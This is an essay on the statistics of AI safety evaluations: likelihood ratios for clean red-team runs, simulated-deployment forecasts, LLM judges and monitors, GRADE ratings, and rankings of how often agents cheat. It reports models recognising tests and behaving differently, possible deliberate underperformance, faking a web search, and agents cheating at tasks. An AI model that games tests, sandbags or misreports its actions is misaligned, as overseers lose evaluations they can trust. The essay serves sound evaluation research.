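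Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within a category, not across categories. Claude 3 Opus had a slightly higher overall refusal rate than Haiku (84.4% against 82.7%), but it refused only 68.8% of requests for sexual content. Adding up the four categories gives about 20,000 answered requests per million for Opus and 12,800 for Haiku. A developer can do this calculation only if a benchmark reports each category separately. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark that does so for 12 kinds of hazard, because deployments face different hazards.

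The weighting leaves out severity, though eleven answers that help people harm themselves may matter more than 11,500 explicit stories. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that WildChat is a biased sample of real use. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts in the same category, and that every such request should be refused. If many real requests about violence are history questions, the estimate is too high.

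In another example, Yu and colleagues account for the severity of failures by estimating the annual copyright liability of a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of requests that are jailbreaks (1%), the chance of a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year, which they offer only as an illustration. It depends heavily on the award figure. The $31,591 is a geometric mean, but an expected cost requires the arithmetic mean, which is about 13 times higher if awards follow a log-normal distribution.

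### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Developers can avoid some of these assumptions by testing a new model on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An LLM grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the same grader counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in the new model's real traffic.

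In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a forecast of no change. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

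At such low rates, the grader's specificity matters a great deal, because a grader with 99.99% specificity would still wrongly flag 10 of every 100,000 replies. The same grader produced both the forecast and the later count, so its false alarms could make the two agree even if both were wrong.

Outside researchers can't use private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, based their forecasts on WildChat, a public dataset, instead. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest, so WildChat is a poor guide to how agents will behave.

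### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

The same reasoning applies when a whole evaluation serves as a test of a model and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures on *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To compare a higher-risk hypothesis with failure rate *p*₁ to a lower-risk one with rate *p*₀, the evaluator divides one chance by the other:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

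*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of a clean result, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77.1% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so someone who thought the two failure rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44% after a clean result.

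Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of prompts needed to reach a target ratio:

*n* = ln(target ratio) / ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]

| Higher rate (compared with half of it) | Ratio for 520 clean prompts | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

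A clean run on a few hundred prompts is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. This weakness is only partly due to the choice of hypotheses. Even if we compared a 0.1% failure rate with a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio for a clean run on 520 prompts would be 0.59.

Kaur derives the target ratio from the harm a wrong decision would do. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% rate and 92,097 at a 0.01% rate.

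One failure in 520 prompts can be evidence for a higher or a lower failure rate, depending on which rates are being compared. If the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the evaluator would expect about five failures or about three, so a single failure favours the lower rate and multiplies the odds of the higher one by 0.15. One reproducible failure nearly settles the separate question of whether a model can produce a harmful output at all, but a clean benchmark run provides hardly any evidence about it.

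### Independent trials, graders and the choice of prompts

The formula assumes the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write many variants of one template. If 520 prompts come from about 21 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a beta-binomial model gives a ratio of 0.28 for 1% against 0.5%, instead of 0.07.

Published results often omit the information needed to make this adjustment. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes elicit a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would encounter.

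The grader's misses also weaken a clean result. If a grader catches only 80% of harmful outputs, 520 clean prompts provide about as much evidence as 416 would with a perfect grader.

A clean result also doesn't limit how often a model could fail in deployment unless the test prompts represent real requests. A model could fail on nearly every request of a kind the test leaves out. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real chat queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

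### Harms too rare for a benchmark

The number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate. If a failure occurs less than about once in 72,000 prompts, a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts doesn't even halve the odds that the system has it. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

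Evaluators can find more failures with the same number of tests by sampling conversations where failures are likely, then weighting the results to estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic. Suppose a failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, and 90% of these failures fall in an identifiable 1% of traffic. A million conversations from that 1% would contain about 9 failures on average, compared with 0.1 in a million conversations sampled from all traffic. This requires knowing where to look, so it doesn't help with failures that nobody anticipated.

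Skilled attackers can also provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, which gives it 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. Matching that would take about 4,400 clean prompts if dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, and a failed campaign is much weaker evidence that a model is acceptable. The success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, so evaluators also need to try the campaign on models known to be acceptable.

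A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, are one campaign. Counting them as a hundred independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### How far a bound on auditing rare errors applies

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves that some audits become harder as models improve. The result is about *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. With *m* labelled cases and an error rate of ε, the best possible estimate of this gap has a worst-case error of roughly

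(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3)

where *L* limits how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes.

Wang's formula doesn't apply to harm rates. A harm rate is a single proportion, so its standard error is about √(ε/*m*). For a rate of 0.1% and 100,000 labelled cases, that is 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the rate. Wang's formula with *L* = 1 gives 0.2 points, twice the rate. An evaluator who used it would wrongly conclude that 100,000 labels are too few to measure the harm.

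Wang also finds a threshold at *m* × ε ≈ 1, below which no method can detect poor calibration. A similar rule holds for harm rates, though simple counting is enough to show it. If the failure rate is 0.1%, 1,000 cases have a 63% chance of including at least one failure, and by the rule of three, about 3,000 cases have a 95% chance.

The distinction between calibration and accuracy matters for Wang's claim that typical improvements on 7 of 11 benchmarks are too small to verify. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, typical gains are 2 to 5 points. The smallest verifiable gain is 3.9 points for calibration, but only about 1.5 points for accuracy by the paper's own formula.

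### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a tumour doesn't change when a radiologist scans it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier could use Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones.

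More recent models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both, and the models' areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 made a sharper distinction, classifying at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

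These experiments have a two-gate design, which would normally inflate accuracy. Here, though, many of the surface clues are legitimate because a model under test could use them too. One exception is the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts. Li and colleagues found that the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores for those transcripts.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about being tested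 to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks had little effect on behaviour. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so studies of these remarks can't establish whether recognition itself changes behaviour.

The problem has already affected a pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the model's system card, which says that the evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it declined to issue a formal assessment.

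The error can go in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Even a modest chance of such behaviour limits what a clean result can show. Suppose a high-risk model fails 1% of the time in real use, and there is a probability *g* that it would recognise the evaluation and behave perfectly throughout. Compared with a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

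*g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.99ⁿ

Clean results on 520 prompts cut the odds of the high-risk hypothesis about 186-fold if *g* is zero, but only 9.5-fold if *g* is 10%. At 10%, even a million clean prompts would cut the odds only tenfold. Kaur likewise argues that when a model adopts a single strategy for all tests, that strategy limits the total information the tests can provide.

### Why pooling doesn't remove a shared error

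Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of real requests of some kind but to only 1% of similar test requests, because it recognises many of them as tests. Ten teams each test it on 500 independent prompts.

| Evidence | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical evaluation | 5 of 500 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| All ten pooled | 50 of 5,000 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.3% |

The interval from one evaluation includes the true rate of 2%, but the pooled interval excludes it. Pooling has made the wrong answer look more certain. If *b* is the error that all *k* evaluations share and *s* is the standard error of each one, the average squared error of the pooled estimate is

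*b*² + *s*²/*k*

More evaluations shrink only the second term. In this example *b* is 1 percentage point and *s* is 0.44, so the typical error falls from 1.09 points with one evaluation to 1.01 with ten.

Tests for heterogeneity wouldn't reveal the problem, because the ten results are consistent. A prediction interval wouldn't either, because it predicts the result of another test with the same flaw. To estimate *b*, evaluators need evidence without that flaw.

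Simulated deployment is one source, because its prompts come from real users. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools have to respond realistically. Williams and colleagues gave a tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When another model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

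Access to a model's internals offers another way to estimate *b*. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need this access to test for deception and loss of control. With it, they could suppress a model's recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. But the suppression may also alter other behaviour, so the size of the change is only a rough estimate of *b*.

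## How published benchmark claims would change

Confidence intervals don't account for shared errors, so readers also need a judgement about how far to trust an estimate. Medical reviewers make this judgement with GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

### How GRADE rates accuracy evidence

Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) explain in *GRADE guidelines* how to apply the GRADE system to tests. Evidence from sound accuracy studies starts at high certainty. Raters then lower the rating, usually one level at a time, for serious problems in any of five domains.

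| Domain | What lowers certainty | Example for an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies that could distort their results | Annotators could see the judge's verdicts |
| Indirectness | Cases, tests or comparisons that differ from those in the question | Staged attacks stand in for ordinary use |
| Inconsistency | Widely different results that nobody can explain | Sensitivity ranges from 50% to 95% with the same prompt |
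| Imprecision | An interval that includes values leading to different decisions | The interval is 72% to 88%, and the minimum is 80% |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies are missing | All the studies are small, come from the judge's developer and report high accuracy |

Raters judge the certainty of sensitivity and specificity estimates separately. In 29 studies of a genetic test for tuberculous meningitis, with 433 patients, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%. The raters did not lower the sensitivity rating for inconsistency, because nearly all the intervals overlapped and laboratories prepared the samples differently. They did lower it to moderate for imprecision, while certainty for specificity was high. For antibody tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs, sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% with little explanation, so the reviewers gave no pooled estimate and lowered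 the rating for inconsistency.

Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. If a panel agrees beforehand that a test needs at least 80% sensitivity, an interval of 82% to 92% is narrow enough, but one of 72% to 88% may not be.

Schünemann and colleagues warn that using Egger's test for publication bias would lead raters to lower certainty too often. They suggest Deeks' test or *trim and fill*, which adds imputed studies until the funnel plot is symmetrical. If adding these studies hardly changes the pooled estimate, raters can leave the certainty rating unchanged.

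### The summary-of-findings table

A summary-of-findings table converts sensitivity and specificity into numbers of cases at prevalences the reader might face, and rates the certainty of each result. Suppose a review of an LLM judge finds a pooled sensitivity of 87% (95% interval 78% to 93%) and a specificity of 95% (92% to 97%).

| Result per 1,000 outputs | If 1% are unsafe | If 10% are unsafe | Certainty |
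|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 9 (8 to 9) | 87 (78 to 93) | Low |
| Unsafe, missed | 1 (1 to 2) | 13 (7 to 22) | Low |
| Safe, cleared | 940 (911 to 960) | 855 (828 to 873) | Moderate |
| Safe, flagged | 50 (30 to 79) | 45 (27 to 72) | Moderate |

In this example, annotators could see the judge's verdicts in most of the studies, which lowers every rating by one level. The ratings for unsafe outputs fall by another level because the developer needs 80% sensitivity and the interval includes lower values. At 1% prevalence this imprecision hardly matters, because it changes the number of missed outputs by only about one per 1,000 outputs.

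Fuller versions of the table add inconclusive results and direct harms of testing, or the outcomes for patients.

### Why better accuracy may not improve outcomes

According to Schünemann and colleagues, a test that doesn't improve outcomes isn't worth using, however accurate it is. CT scans, for example, miss fewer stones in the ureter than an older X-ray method. But the extra stones they find are smaller and more likely to pass without treatment, so the benefit of finding them is uncertain.

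A less accurate test can also be more useful. Leeflang and colleagues note that a new test may help patients because it is less invasive, suits more people or allows earlier treatment. Suppose one LLM judge catches 95% of an agent's destructive actions but reads the transcripts overnight, while another catches 80% before the agent carries them out. The second judge would prevent far more damage.

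The most direct evidence comes from a *test-treat trial*, in which researchers randomly assign patients to different testing strategies and compare their health afterwards. An AI developer could randomly assign user sessions to run with or without a judge and count the harmful incidents. If incidents occur in 1 in 10,000 sessions, the developer would need about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a judge that halves them. Accuracy studies are much cheaper, so reviewers often have to infer outcomes from accuracy.

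Most published AI claims rest on one evaluation, so GRADE can't rate them formally as a body of evidence. Its five domains are still a good guide to what is missing from a claim.

### A ranking of agents by how often they cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It ranks 20 models on how often their agents cheat at ordinary tasks, measured as the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios". GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

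The 0.8% cheating rate that Faisal reports for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes it as a percentage "of scenarios", but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Repeated runs show how consistently an agent behaves in one scenario, but they provide little evidence about how it would behave in others. The sample size for that question is at most 25, and effectively smaller if scenarios from the same environment resemble each other.

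A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%. A single scenario could therefore account for the entire 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models.

The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's score comes from cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, the 95% interval for the difference between the two models is about −0.4 to 7.0 points. Comparing them scenario by scenario would probably narrow that interval. But the 47-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to the choice of 25 similar scenarios.

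The order might also change with other prompts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. It reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

Cheating rates also vary widely between audits, partly because the audits divide by different totals. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the ordinary prompt and contrasts this with an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found it in 0.3% of all logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench. Only 41.5% of Kouremetis's runs succeeded, so the newer figure is about 15% of all runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure.

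Publication bias is a smaller concern for the tracker, because Gray Swan says that it publishes every result. It also keeps the test items private, which reduces the risk of contamination. Faisal reports that the company sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself. To interpret the rates fully, a reader would also need the error rates of whatever method labels a run as cheating, and some evidence on whether the models recognised the scenarios as tests. The ranking could be reworded as follows:

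> Across 25 private scenarios in 11 environments, agents based on GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, and those based on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (interval for Opus 5.5: 1.2% to 7.8%). The order of these three might change on new scenarios. Agents based on Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) cheated far more often, and would probably still do so on similar scenarios.

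### A failure rate graded by a language model

AI developers' system cards often report how frequently a model misbehaved according to an LLM judge. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures cheating the same way, using an LLM monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it misses. Because the monitor may miss some cases, UK AISI tells readers to treat its rates as "lower-bound estimates".

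The share of runs that a monitor flags is a lower bound on the true rate of cheating only if the monitor's misses outnumber its false alarms. Suppose 5% of runs involve cheating and the monitor catches 80% of them. It then misses cheating in 1% of all runs, so its false alarms must stay below 1% of all runs, which requires a specificity of about 99%. With a specificity of 97%, it would flag 6.9% of runs, which is above the true rate of 5%.

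A reader needs to know how often the monitor flags honest runs, whether the known cases of cheating include some that earlier versions of the monitor missed, and whether staff refined the monitor on different cases from the ones used to test it.

Without a measured specificity, the safest wording is:

> The monitor flagged cheating in this share of runs. The true rate is higher if the monitor had more misses than false alarms, and lower if it had fewer.

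With enough data on the monitor's errors, the claim can be much more specific. These figures are invented:

> The monitor flagged 50 of 1,000 runs (5.0%). In separate checks, it caught 40 of 50 runs with known cheating and wrongly flagged 5 of 500 honest ones. The cheating rate corrected for these errors is 5.1% (95% interval 2.9% to 7.2%).

### A judge that agrees with people 82% of the time

In the 2024 experiment *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, three language models wrote lists of possible diagnoses for medical cases, and GPT-4 checked whether each list contained the correct one. Its verdicts matched physicians' in "more than 82%" of cases (966 of 1,176), and the paper concludes that GPT-4's accuracy at this task is "comparable to that of physicians". The models are old, but claims about current judges often take the same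 form.

Two physicians agreed with each other on 88.8% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.75, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. If both physicians said "yes" about equally often, one answer made up roughly two-thirds of their verdicts. A grader that always gave that answer, without reading the lists, would have agreed with them about 66% of the time. GPT-4's 82% is only about halfway between that 66% and perfect agreement.

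Like any agreement rate, the 82% also doesn't show which errors GPT-4 made. If two-thirds of the lists contained the right diagnosis, GPT-4 could have accepted more than half of the lists that lacked it and still reached 82% agreement.

GPT-4's agreement with physicians also depended on which model wrote the list. Kappa was 0.67 for Google Bard's lists and 0.63 for LLaMA 2's, but only 0.47 for GPT-4's own. GPT-4 may have graded its own lists differently. Another possible explanation is that its lists contained the right diagnosis more often, which raises chance agreement and can lower kappa even when the grader's error rates stay the same.

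GPT-4 and physicians agreed on whether a list contained the correct diagnosis for 82% of 1,176 lists. Two physicians agreed on 89%. Agreement beyond chance was lowest on lists that GPT-4 had written (kappa 0.47). These figures do not show how often GPT-4 wrongly accepted or rejected a list.

### A pooled accuracy of 52.1%

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of how well generative AI models diagnose medical cases. The studies came from 18,371 records found in a search for work published between June 2018 and June 2024. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 40. The abstract reports "an overall diagnostic accuracy of 52.1%", with a 95% interval of 47.0% to 57.1%.

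This interval describes the average, but individual studies' results varied widely around it. If each study had roughly equal weight, the interval implies a standard deviation between studies of about 23 percentage points, so a new study could find an accuracy anywhere from below 10% to above 90%. Study characteristics, such as medical specialty and type of task, explained 45% of the variation. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the studies didn't report their prompts in a standard way, so the review could not separate results by prompting method.

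Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias with PROBAST, a tool for assessing studies of prediction models. The main reasons were small test sets, some with only 6 cases, and undisclosed training data, which made it unclear whether a model had been trained on the test cases. Studies at low risk gave similar results, so Takita and colleagues infer that the high-risk studies did not substantially affect their findings. This similarity is reasonable evidence against a large difference between the two groups, but it can't rule out an error that both share.

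Egger's test suggested publication bias (P = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because the test is prone to false alarms in accuracy studies.

The comparison with physicians also needs careful wording. Physicians overall were 9.9 points more accurate than the models (−2.3 to 22.0), with experts ahead by 15.8 points (4.4 to 27.1) and non-experts by 0.6 points (−14.5 to 15.7). The non-expert difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that models and non-experts are equally accurate, because the interval includes a lead of about 15 points for either side. Only 17 of the studies tested physicians, so the overall comparison is partly indirect.

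For someone asking how accurate current models are, the evidence has serious problems with bias, inconsistency and indirectness. Lowering the rating once for each leaves it at very low certainty. The claim holds up better as a statement about the past:

> In 83 studies published from June 2018 to June 2024, mostly of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, generative AI models gave the correct diagnosis in 52% of cases on average (95% interval 47% to 57%). Results differed greatly between studies, and 76% were at high risk of bias. The average does not describe any one model or any model released since.

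### Whether AI changes too fast for meta-analysis

Takita and colleagues published their review in March 2025, nine months after their search ended. By December 2026, Gray Swan was testing models released more than two years after that search. A critic could reasonably object that any pooled AI score will be out of date before anyone can use it.

A *living review* reduces the delay, because reviewers keep searching and update the results as new studies appear. But the studies themselves often test models that are already well behind the best available. A living review also has to report each model separately, since adding new models to an old average would only change the mix of models being averaged. Frequent updates also make false positives more likely. If reviewers test for a difference at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, they have about a 19% chance of at least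 one false positive.

Gray Swan's tracker is close to a living record, since the company adds new models as they come out. But all the tests come from one team, so an error in that team's methods wouldn't show up in the record. Benchmarks also change: the tracker's changelog for December 2026 lists version 2.0 of its test of hidden instructions. Scores from different versions shouldn't be combined into one trend without checking that they are comparable.

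Another response is to include the release date in a meta-regression:

logit(accuracy) = μ + β × release date + variation between studies

The review by Takita and colleagues did not adjust for release date, but it lists the models in each study, so another team could make the adjustment. Using the trend to estimate the accuracy of later models is harder. Suppose the regression estimates 60% accuracy for models released in mid-2024 and a slope of 0.5 logits a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.9. It would predict 84% accuracy for models released two and a half years later, with a range of 66% to 93% from the uncertainty in the slope alone.

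The slope may also be biased. Newer models have more recent training data, so they are more likely to have seen published cases, which would make progress look faster. Researchers may give newer models harder cases, which would make progress look slower. Comparing models on the same cases avoids this difference in difficulty, and about 20 of the 83 studies tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But two models provide only two release dates, too few to establish a trend.

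The strongest reply to the objection is that knowledge about study design stays useful longer than scores do. Leeflang and colleagues wrote in 2013 that early guidelines for reviewing diagnostic tests were still "very relevant and current" after almost 20 years, even though the tests had changed. None of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations for benchmarks depends on a particular model.

Meta-analysis can also estimate the effect of a design choice directly. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt cut the odds of cheating by about 80%. Reviewers could pool odds ratios like this one from studies of different models, even if the underlying cheating rates differed widely. Medical researchers pooled ratios this way when they compared case-control studies with other studies of the same test.

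Design effects can still change between generations of models. The strictest prompt had the opposite effect on four of the 22 models, and test recognition has become a greater concern as models have got better at it. Reviewers should therefore estimate each effect separately for older and newer models before relying on it for the next release.
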